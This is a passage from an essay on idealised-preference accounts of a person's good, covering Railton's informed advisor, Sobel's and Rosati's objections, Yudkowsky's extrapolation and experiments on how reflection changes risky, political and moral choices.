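In the experiments described so far, people learned one fact, or researchers compared them with others who knew somewhat more. Philosophers' definitions of a person's good require much more knowledge. In them, *K*\* includes every relevant fact and an accurate sense of what each possible life would be like from the inside. No experiment can give someone that much knowledge, so philosophers argue about whether there is an answer to what a person would want if she knew everything, and whether she would have any reason to care about it.

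### Brandt's test and Railton's advisor

In Brandt's test, a person examines one desire at a time to see whether it survives repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. He pictures the available facts at moments when they might influence what he wants. Nobody tells him what he ought to want, so Brandt could describe the process as value-free.

The test works best on likes and fears acquired by accident. Suppose a man has avoided all dogs since a spaniel knocked him over when he was four. If he reminded himself whenever he met a dog that very few of them hurt anyone, his fear would probably weaken. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical book chapter, describes the therapy as essentially an attempt to modify childhood associations of this kind. On that reading, Brandt's test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The compulsive eater suggests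 that it doesn't fully do that either, since the eater's craving is unhealthy and survives the therapy.

Becoming informed can also change what a person needs, and Railton revised the idea to allow for this. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller abroad who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would soon help Lonnie feel better and would also ease his homesickness.

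For the drink, we could simply ask what Lonnie would want if he knew what Lonnie-Plus knows. But suppose Lonnie is also lost and wants a map. Lonnie-Plus already knows every street, so he has no use for one. If Lonnie's good were whatever his informed self wanted to have, a map would be no good to Lonnie. Railton's own example is information in general: the informed self wants no more of it, because he has it all. Writing *A* for the actual person and *A*+ for the informed one, we can put the two definitions side by side:

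- Simple version: *x* is good for *A* if *A*+ would want *x*.
- Railton's version: *x* is good for *A* if *A*+ would want *A* to want *x*, supposing that *A*+ were about to find himself in *A*'s place.

On the second definition, Lonnie should have both the map and the water. The definition also helps with a case from Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011). A labourer with little schooling has an informed self who has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the evening on a hard proof is weak evidence of how the labourer should spend his.

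Railton admits that *A*+ may find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside when he thinks about *A*. He compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures, and thinks it calls for caution rather than scepticism, since asking people about their ordinary preferences can change those preferences too. He also argues that water is good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie (his dehydration, his tastes, the drinks he can get), not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to have it. Lonnie-Plus wants him to have water because of those same facts, so if we could learn them some other way, we might not need Lonnie-Plus.

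### Lives that have to be lived to be known

An advisor who knows about dehydration can choose between milk and water, but choosing between whole lives is much harder. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable, because people cannot properly judge some lives without living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have.

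Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses first kisses to illustrate a problem with consulting a fully informed advisor. The advisor needs to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but someone who has already kissed many people can't experience the next kiss as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.

The same difficulty arises if the advisor lives through a woman's possible lives one after another. An advisor who lives as a nun and then as a soldier may prefer a different life from one who lives as a soldier first. Three lives can come in six different orders and ten lives in 3,628,800, and no order is obviously the right one. This directly challenges Railton's hope of reaching full information by small steps, which depended on the order making no difference.

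One way round the problem is for the advisor to forget each life before she starts the next and recover all her memories at the end. Having been a soldier then doesn't affect how she experiences the convent. But she still has to compare the two lives afterwards, when she remembers both. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life, with a very different outlook, may be quite unlike having lived it. Prayer that gave the nun great peace might seem absurd to someone who also remembers a war, and her judgement of the convent would then reflect the mixture of memories as much as the life itself.

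Living hundreds of lives and remembering them all at once might also drive her mad. We could require the advisor to stay sane, but perhaps nobody much like the original woman could. An advisor who could might be too different from her to be the standard for what is good for her.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a related objection about choices that change who a person is, such as between a religious and a secular life, or a life in the arts and one in business. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream can try both and keep the same tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to change so completely from one to the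 other that she would have no settled character with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to trouble. That seems right, but it is little help to someone who needs the advisor's verdict.

Yudkowsky replied to Sobel's objections that an extrapolation need not live any of the lives. It can predict what a person would feel and want in each one without taking on those feelings and wants. For example, if Yudkowsky were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea. He thinks an extrapolator should know this but not treat it as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to work out how his present values would judge the addict's life, including whatever those values imply about satisfying desires he might acquire later.

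The heroin example weakens one part of Sobel's case, because if the addict is the worst judge of whether to start taking heroin, we can't assume that someone who has lived a life always judges it best. But the example doesn't show that a model could capture what a first kiss is like without anyone experiencing it. Yudkowsky concedes that his proposal partly replaces this difficulty with another, since he doesn't know how to build something that cares about conscious experiences and models them well without being conscious itself.

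Judging by present values protects people from addiction, but it may also rule out changes that we would ordinarily call growing up. A man who gives little weight to other people's feelings might find his friendships far more rewarding if he became more sympathetic, and be glad of the change. Judging by his present values, he might reject that life for the same reason he would reject heroin, which is that he would enjoy it only after it had changed him. This problem would not arise if he already wanted to become a better friend, but some people have no such wish.

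### When informed selves disagree

Even if every informed version of a person could judge all her possible lives, there would still be many such versions, because people's outlooks change. A woman's fully informed self at 20 might recommend adventure, and her fully informed self at 60 might recommend security. Sobel sees no good way to settle such disagreements. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and combining the verdicts requires a rule for weighing them against each other. We would need some reason to expect all the versions to agree.

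Railton has a partial reply, because his full definition concerns what is good for someone at a particular time, given the facts about her then. He also accepts that a person's fully informed advisor might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which seems harmless, since she would just have several equally good options. But defining her good at a particular time helps more with choices that matter only in the moment, such as whether to drink a glass of water, than with choices that span decades, such as how much to pay into a pension. She pays into the pension when she is young and lives on it when she is old, so knowing what is good for her at each age doesn't tell us how much she should save.

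Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson consider Sobel's objections with CEV in mind and suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An extrapolator models many versions of the person, which start from different ages and follow different paths, and appoints some as delegates. The delegates vote on what the person should do and can trade votes.

Suppose a 30-year-old lawyer is thinking of becoming a musician. Of her 100 delegates, each representing a version of her, 60 slightly prefer law and 40 care intensely about music. A simple vote would keep her at the firm. But if the 60 care more about her having some savings than about which job she does, the delegates can make a deal, and the parliament advises her to leave in two years, once she has saved some money. Bargaining gives weight to how much each version cares as well as to how many hold each view.

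The parliament also avoids the need for amnesia, because each delegate has lived only one life, but this also means that no delegate can compare all the possible lives from experience. Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge this limit and note that the choice of delegates matters. If most of the possible paths would drive the person mad, most delegates picked at random would be mad. Sane delegates might be biased too, and vote for whatever would make the actual person turn out like them. Someone has to choose the paths, the number of seats for each and the voting rules, and different choices could produce different advice for the same lawyer.

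Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that a method for finding out what someone values doesn't have to be perfect. Railton is trying to define a person's good, so a gap in his definition leaves some questions about her good with no answer. CEV needs only an estimate accurate enough to act on. This is a fair distinction, and it holds for ordinary advice too, since a doctor can be right about the treatment without having a theory of health. But it helps only where there is something to estimate. If the lawyer's verdict depends on the voting rules, a more careful simulation won't show which rules are correct.

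Yudkowsky calls this "spread", and he thinks Bostrom's parliament is the best available model for dealing with it. An extrapolator could report that 90 of the delegates want her to see a doctor about her cough and that they are evenly split over the music. She could then see the doctor and make up her own mind about the music.

### Whether the advisor's word should count

The informed self might also give terrible advice. Sobel suggests that a perfected self might decide the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might think about ourselves if an accident were to leave us with severe brain damage. The perfected self might think this because the actual person's life is so much worse than its own, even if that life is good by ordinary standards.

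Yudkowsky traces the problem to people measuring gains and losses from their current position, and typically feeling a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. In an invented example, the perfected life is worth 100, the actual life 30 and death 0. If the perfected self counts losses double, she values the actual life at 2 × (30 − 100) = −140. If she thinks of death as involving no gains or losses, and so leaves it at 0, death seems better to her than the actual life.

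She mistakenly measures only the life, and not death, against her own position. Measured the same way, death would score 2 × (0 − 100) = −200, which is worse than −140. Yudkowsky's solution is to value outcomes directly in the extrapolation, comparing 30 with 0, and to include an accurate model of how the actual person would experience her life. The extrapolation would then reflect the great joy that a modest improvement could bring her. This removes the argument for death that comes from comparison alone. But a perfected self might also have different standards, and score the actual life below zero even without the comparison. The parliament doesn't help here, as Muehlhauser and Williamson admit, because all its members could share the same contempt.

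An advisor may also reach reasonable conclusions that fail to move the person she is advising. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's account, the advisor to a woman who freely points out her friends' faults has to understand how this makes the friends feel, and so needs empathy that the woman may lack. The advisor then wants her to be gentler. But the woman may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate would be to learn that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wanted her to order chocolate pie.

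The advisor's greater powers might themselves give her different values. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations an idealization removes are fundamental to how we come to value things. For example, a football fan loves the suspense of a close match, but an advisor who already knows every result feels none. She can remember that the fan cares about it, but she may no longer understand why.

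Rosati allows that we could still respect the informed self's judgement if her viewpoint answered the concerns that made us want more information. Lonnie wants to feel better, so he has good reason to listen to Lonnie-Plus about water. The tactless woman has less reason to listen if she never wondered how her friends felt. If she did care about being a good friend but never managed to be one, Beaulieu (1997) replies on behalf of full-information accounts that we can count her ideals among her motivations, so that her advisor starts from them as well as from her habits. This is close to counting Fred's wish to be free of hatred as part of *V*.

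Sarch (2010) instead rejects the premise that something can benefit a person for its own sake only if she is capable of caring about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments establishes it. If he is right, gentleness could be good for the tactless woman even if she could never care about it. But this is of limited help to defenders of extrapolated volition, because the appeal of their idea was that it started from the person's own wants. They would need some other justification for telling her that something she could never care about is good for her.

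Shemmer points out that the definition also doesn't say what the advisor is trying to do. She could know everything and still want leisure for herself and hard labour for the actual person because she enjoys seeing that person suffer. We could require her to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the definition was supposed to explain. Zhuang (2025) raises a similar dilemma for Railton, arguing that his account either struggles to explain why the advisor's wishes should guide anyone or becomes circular.

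Circularity is a serious fault in a definition of "good", but it doesn't stop Fred's friend from helping him, because the friend can want what is good for Fred without defining the word. It is harder for the friend to know when his own enthusiasm has taken over. Shemmer also gives an example of this, in which an informed self converts to a religion that the facts allow but don't require, and wants the actual person to convert as well, though the actual person sees no reason to. Shemmer proposes that the advisor may recommend only what she could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone whom that person reasonably trusts. She could therefore recommend the glass of water but not the conversion.

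Shemmer argues that the resulting account still clashes with what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. The account does seem sensible as a limit on what one person may do for another, and it resembles Yudkowsky's idea of distance, which depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. *On the limits of idealized values* goes further, arguing that hypothetical selves cannot tell anyone what to value unless that person chooses to let them.

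### Knowing more without knowing everything

Many of these objections depend on the advisor being fully informed. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the advisor knows everything about the options, and that Rosati might accept an account based on everything the person is capable of knowing. In 2009 Sobel himself still considered informed desires the most plausible basis for an account of well-being, though he had not answered all the criticisms.

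Sobel's reason is that people can be wrong about what the things they want are like. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would get. She needs an accurate idea of the real marriage, which her married friends might be able to give her, but she doesn't need to live through every marriage she could have. Sobel compares the task to an ice-cream tasting in which the organisers cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the flavours to give each taster an accurate experience of each one. They can do this without deciding in advance which flavour people ought to like.

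The examples that make full-information theories attractive involve learning only a single fact. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who loses his desire for a drink when he learns that it is poison, and a spectator at a trial who no longer wants to see a man hanged after learning that the man is the defence lawyer. Loeb criticises the step from such cases to knowing all the facts, which would take a person many lifetimes to learn. But he also sees a problem with counting only what the science of the day can supply, as Brandt did, because a person's good would then depend on the date. Smoking could have been good for a man in 1900 and bad for an identical man in 2000, although it would have damaged their lungs equally.

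That is a strong objection to a definition, but it matters less to someone giving advice, who can use only the evidence that exists. A doctor in 1900 who saw no harm in cigarettes made an honest mistake about what her patient would have wanted if he had known more. We can call it a mistake only by referring to facts she did not have. So an adviser still needs the idea of a better-informed choice, but does not need to define the best-informed choice possible.

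Velleman (1988) raised a difficulty that affects small corrections as well. Brandt asks people to picture the facts vividly, but they can picture the same facts in many ways, which may motivate them differently. A patient deciding whether to have a knee operation could watch a film of the surgeon cutting into the joint, or a film of a similar patient climbing the stairs a year later. Both films are accurate and vivid, but the first might put him off the operation and the second might persuade him to have it. Showing him both may not help, because his choice may depend on which he sees last.

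This makes no difference in Fred's case. Whether his friend tells him where the diamond is, draws a diagram or lifts the lid, Fred will ask for box B, because he already has a goal that determines which fact matters and what to do about it. He can also easily accept the advice as his own. Sobel's objections don't arise either, since Fred doesn't have to compare two lives or become a different person to see which box to choose. Even a philosopher who rejects informed selves altogether can make this correction. Sobel describes Donald Hubin's view, on which only what a person already wants for its own sake matters, and information helps him get it.

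Corrections become doubtful when the information changes what someone wants for its own sake, or how much he minds something. The man who stopped eating veal after watching a film had learned only a little, but Velleman's question still applies to him, because a written description of the same farm might not have had the same effect. Rosati's question also applies if he had cared nothing for calves before. An extrapolator can at least test for Velleman's problem by giving the patient with the bad knee the same facts in words, figures and film, in different orders and on different days. If he chooses the operation every time, we have good reason to think he would want it with fuller knowledge. If his choice keeps changing with the presentation, more facts about knees may not settle what he would want.

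## Correcting for slow and limited thinking

People can have all the facts they need and still choose badly because they haven't worked out what those facts imply. To correct for this, an extrapolator improves a person's thinking, from *T* to *T*\*, while keeping their knowledge, *K*, fixed. But more thinking can have three effects, and some are safer than others.

Suppose a woman is choosing a phone contract so that her elderly mother can always reach her. She makes a multiplication error and picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical deals. She would catch the error if she took more care. With more ingenuity, she might see that a cheap handset by the bed, without a contract, would meet her aim better than either deal. If she reflected more, she might ask why she has to be reachable at every hour, and decide that her mother could ring a neighbour instead.

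She still wants what she wanted before after she corrects the sum and thinks of the handset. But when she decides not to be reachable, she has come to a new conclusion about what to aim at. She may have uncovered a wish for peace that she always had, or the reflection may have given her a new wish, in which case *V* has changed along with *T*.

Slips are the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can detect some of them without knowing what a person wants. If someone accepts a gamble but refuses it when the question is worded differently, at least one of her answers doesn't match her preferences, unless she doesn't care whether she takes the gamble.

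### Students reconsider their own gambles

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, looked for contradictions of this kind in choices about retirement. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between imaginary investment plans that would set how much they could spend each year from age 65. In one version, the safer of two plans pays $150,000 a year if a first coin toss goes well. If it goes badly, a second toss decides between $108,000 and $52,000. The riskier plan is the same, except that if the first toss goes well, a second toss decides between $225,000 and $108,000.

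The students also saw such plans with the tosses already combined. The safer plan then gives a 50 per cent chance of $150,000, a 25 per cent chance of $108,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $52,000. The riskier one gives a 25 per cent chance of $225,000, a 50 per cent chance of $108,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $52,000. The two versions differ only in whether the arithmetic has been done, yet about a quarter of choices in pairs like this were inconsistent.

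Expected utility theory, economists' standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out such reversals. Under its most disputed rule, the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one a person prefers. Most people find this hard to grasp at first, so Benjamin and colleagues broke it into six simpler rules, each requiring the same choice in two displays. They also tested transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

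After the first round of choices, the computer showed each student pairs of their answers that broke one of the six rules and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could change either answer, both or neither. When their choices formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they could rank the options or decline to. The computer also showed them some pairs that were already consistent, as a placebo, to see how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it. Each session had two rounds for inconsistent pairs and two for circles. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the session.

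Those 237 students changed inconsistent pairs of choices to make them agree 46.0 per cent of the time, but changed only 1.9 per cent of the placebo pairs. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number, and circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Before they began, more than half the students had said they could imagine having circular preferences about prizes on a game show, but few kept their own circular preferences when they could rank the options.

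A student could make her answers agree by settling on either one, so consistency alone doesn't show that she has found out what she wants. If she chose one only to be consistent, she might choose the other a few weeks later. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared choices across the two sessions. The students' first answers matched 68.1 per cent of the time and their reconsidered answers 72.2 per cent, so reconsidering made their choices only slightly more stable.

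### Less noise, and roughly the same taste for risk

To find out whether the students had become more or less cautious, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that treats each choice as a stable attitude to risk plus a random error. They estimated that more thinking reduced the variance of the errors by about 70 per cent, and found no evidence that it systematically changed the average attitude.

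But the students' actual choices shifted towards the riskier plans, by about 0.37 percentage points per round in Benjamin and colleagues' comparison. This can happen even if nobody's attitude to risk changes. Suppose a student would always choose the riskier plan if she thought clearly, but slips on three questions in ten. Each slip gives a safe answer, since that is the only alternative. If she then slips on only one question in ten, her risky choices rise from 70 to 90 per cent, and an observer might wrongly conclude that thinking had made her more willing to take risks.

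This complicates the earlier distinction between random and systematic gaps. Random errors can still push choices in one direction when a person's settled preference lies well to one side of the available options. A friend of the invented student could correctly predict that she would choose too cautiously without believing that she was too cautious a person.

The result about average attitudes also depends on the model's assumptions being right, for example that people feel the same about a gamble if all the sums in it double. The students were also fairly relaxed about risk from the start. Their average age was 21, and Benjamin and colleagues caution that older people might change more.

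When researchers gave the students a list of reasons for revising their choices, they chose "I made a mistake when I first chose" 46 per cent of the time and "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" 38 per cent of the time. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. They may be right, but taken literally, the second answer means that *V* changed. Even when the choices involve only coin tosses and sums of money, people can't always tell whether they have corrected a mistake or changed their minds about what they like.

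### The rule people kept breaking

After reconsidering, students did not break one of the six rules any less often. They broke it in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Under this rule, a person's later choices should be the same whether or not she passed up an earlier option to reach them. Suppose a student has to choose between a guaranteed $72,000 a year and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. Her choice shouldn't depend on whether she turned down a guaranteed $100,000 to get there.

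Perhaps some of the students cared about what they had given up. To someone with $100,000 in mind, $72,000 feels like a loss, and they may gamble to avoid it. Benjamin and colleagues worked out that a simple theory of this kind predicts bolder choices after turning down the safe option, but they found that about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. So the remaining violations may reflect real preferences, but no single preference explains them all.

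This exception helps to answer the main worry about the experiment, which is that students gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The computer told them that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" another plan in another, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that the word "but" hints at a mistake. The plans also kept the same letters across displays, which made it easy to see which answers were supposed to match. But if students had only been trying to please the researchers, we would expect them to have given up violations of all six rules. Students were also slightly more likely to say that they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted when they kept an inconsistency (3 per cent) than when they removed one (1 per cent).

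People also correct some of their slips when nobody points out a contradiction. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their consistency with expected utility theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index where 1 is perfect. They removed far fewer slips than the students in Benjamin and colleagues' own study did.

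### Do people want to follow the rules?

The dispute behind these experiments goes back to 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put two questions to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. In a common textbook version, the first question is a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

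That breaks the independence axiom, because the second question is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Savage made this pair of choices himself, but on reflection he changed one and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices perfectly reasonable, since someone who gives up a certain million and gets nothing may regret it bitterly.

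In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against the rules, and discuss them with him for about half an hour before revising their choices. Most of their choices followed the rules either at the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he might have swayed the executives unintentionally. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for both sides, without a discussion, and many kept choices that broke the rules. Benjamin and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, people rated the argument against the independence axiom as stronger even though most of their own choices obeyed it.

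Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, judged people's choices by rules those people had accepted. They asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted each of a series of rules to make a choice for them, for real money, or would rather choose for themselves. The list included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A for anyone who preferred A to B and B to C. About 85 per cent accepted a typical rule and about 10 per cent accepted its opposite, so people weren't agreeing to everything. Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had rejected it.

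When a person's gambles conflicted with a rule she had accepted, she could change the gambles, drop the rule or leave things as they were. Overall, people changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict alone in 37 per cent. The results varied greatly between rules:

| Rule | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
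|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question returns | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch because an option you rejected is gone | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't go round in circles (transitivity) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part that both gambles share is replaced | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch when both gambles are mixed with a third (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chances throughout (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |

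The most surprising result, in the last row, is that people left about half their violations of dominance uncorrected. Ninety per cent accepted this rule, more than any other, and it is hard to see why anyone who wanted the money would reject it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people corrected themselves least on the three rules that involve mixing chances, and say they can't tell whether people disagreed with these rules or had trouble following the explanation.

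In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data from this experiment, giving each person and rule more equal weight. They tested whether people changed their gambles to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit its opposite, and found a clear difference for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about rejected options. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for rejected options, though with smaller effects. For some of the other rules, the original data could hardly have shown a difference. For example, people violated the opposite of the rule about repeated questions only seven times, which left little to compare. For independence, however, a separate online experiment also found no difference.

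Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a violation that people leave uncorrected may still be a mistake, and they need a better explanation rather than more time.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reach a less favourable verdict on the rules. They left out the absurd opposites, which might have made the real rules look good by comparison, and chose gambles in which regret could give people a reason to break a rule. For example, a number drawn from 1 to 100 decides what each of two gambles pays:

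| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of €30. Gamble 1 has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38 per cent, so Gamble 1 is better on the chances alone. But if the number falls in the last column, someone who took Gamble 1 gets nothing and sees that she would have won €30 with Gamble 2. She might choose Gamble 2 to avoid that regret, or because she added up the chances wrongly.

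The 237 people in the main analysis could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the rule, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that clearly fit one of these groups were intentional. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations only for dominance. Circular choices were more often intentional than mistaken, although the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study mostly abandoned theirs.

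These definitions would wrongly count someone as breaking a rule on purpose if she never understood it, declined it and then changed nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, conversely, leaves out people who rejected a rule from the start, because only those who had accepted it could revise their violations. Both kinds of evidence support correcting a person who contradicts herself in a simple way and says so when she notices. They do not justify assuming that everyone, given time, would accept expected utility theory, since someone who would rather avoid regret than gain four percentage points in her chance of €9 may be thinking perfectly well.

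### Thinking together about politics

Political opinions rarely contradict each other as plainly as two answers about a coin toss, so to find out what people would think after reflection, researchers have to get them to reflect. The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. The participants read briefing papers checked by advocates on different sides, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question competing experts. They then answer the survey again.

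The changes can be large. In polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) reports on a weekend in 2019 that brought together more than 500 American voters. A separate group stayed at home and answered the same surveys. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

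Shifts like these are much bigger than the effects of telling people a single fact, and unlike simulations of "enlightened preferences", they are changes in what real people said. But it is hard to know what caused them, because within about two days participants learn facts (*K*), think harder (*T*), hear from people unlike themselves and know that others are watching.

Farrar and colleagues (2010) separated some of these effects in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants discussed the local airport first, and the other half first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue. The researchers surveyed them between the two sessions, so they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had so far only had the chance to read about it. Discussion changed opinions about revenue sharing, which few people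 had considered before, much more than opinions about the airport, which residents had argued over for years. This is what we would expect if further thought corrects people's opinions more on topics they have thought about less.

People's views after discussion also depend on whom they talk to. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, into groups with one another, and did the same in conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and civil unions, people in Boulder became more liberal and people in Colorado Springs more conservative, even when they gave their views privately. Fishkin's polls try to prevent this with mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefing papers. Still, if a woman from Boulder would move left after talking to her neighbours and towards the centre after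 a weekend with a national sample, there is no single answer to what she would think after discussion.

### Thinking about right and wrong

Moral arguments often try to change people's ends directly, and ethics classes are a natural place to study their effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity.

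The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. This is unusually good evidence that about an hour of moral argument can change what people do, because it doesn't rely on self-reports.

As with the man who gave up veal after watching a film, it isn't obvious whether the class filled a gap in the students' reasoning or gave them a new concern for animals.

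The video could also have worked simply by upsetting people. In a follow-up published in 2021, the same researchers showed factory-farm footage to only some of the students. They found no difference between the two groups in opinions or pledges about meat, so the footage doesn't seem to explain the change in opinions. It may, however, have increased the effect on meat purchases. Neither result shows whether the argument revealed the students' values or changed them.

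*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether professional philosophers give steadier answers to moral questions than other academics and members of the public, as we would expect if thinking a great deal about morality revealed settled values. Some of the questions resembled the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one or, in another version, pushes a man in front of it. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first. The philosophers' verdicts depended on the order about as much as everyone else's did. The order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

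In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different ways of describing the case. The effect of order did not shrink, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

Wanting to be consistent may make this worse. Someone who has condemned the push, and sees no relevant difference between it and the diversion, will condemn the diversion too, while someone who starts by approving of the diversion may approve of the push for the same reason. Both may end up with consistent, well-argued views that contradict each other. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether students' choices between gambles converged by bringing them back weeks later, and found a small movement towards the same answers. The philosophers' results give less reason to hope for that in ethics,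 at least for cases as finely balanced as the trolley problem. Anyone modelling what a person would think after a thousand years of reflection would have to know which dilemma she considered first.

### When thinking makes choices worse

Some psychologists have argued that more thinking can leave people with a worse choice by their own standards. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who did only this agreed fairly well with those of a panel of trained tasters (a correlation of 0.55). The ratings of students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them agreed much less (0.11).

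Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as lumpiness, and then adjust their ratings to match. But a student is not wrong to disagree with expert tasters, because she is the one eating the jam. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues used a more suitable measure, which was how satisfied students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied a few weeks later.

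The jam experiment had only 49 participants, and small studies often overestimate effects. A better-known claim from the same area is that people choose better between complicated options if something distracts them from thinking. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested this on 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that the apparent benefit came mainly from studies with small samples. These findings are a reason to avoid relying heavily on a few striking results, though they don't refute Wilson and Schooler, who studied the effect of giving reasons rather than distraction.

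Giving reasons seems to help with some tasks and hurt with others. Benjamin and colleagues cite evidence that it improves people's answers to classroom mathematics problems, but can worsen them on puzzles that need a sudden insight and on choices that depend on feelings. They also found two papers on risky choices. In one, writing down reasons removed the effect of describing outcomes as lives saved rather than lives lost. In the other, it only reduced the effect of wording. So an extrapolator might reasonably have a person write out her reasons for choosing a pension, but let her choose a poster by looking at it.

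### When to stop

A natural rule is to keep thinking until the answer stops changing. Benjamin and colleagues' students had not reached that point after eight rounds. Their inconsistencies were still falling, and some old ones had returned at the start of the second session. People also get tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In a version that charged $1 for declining a rule, which gave people more conflicts, the share left alone rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

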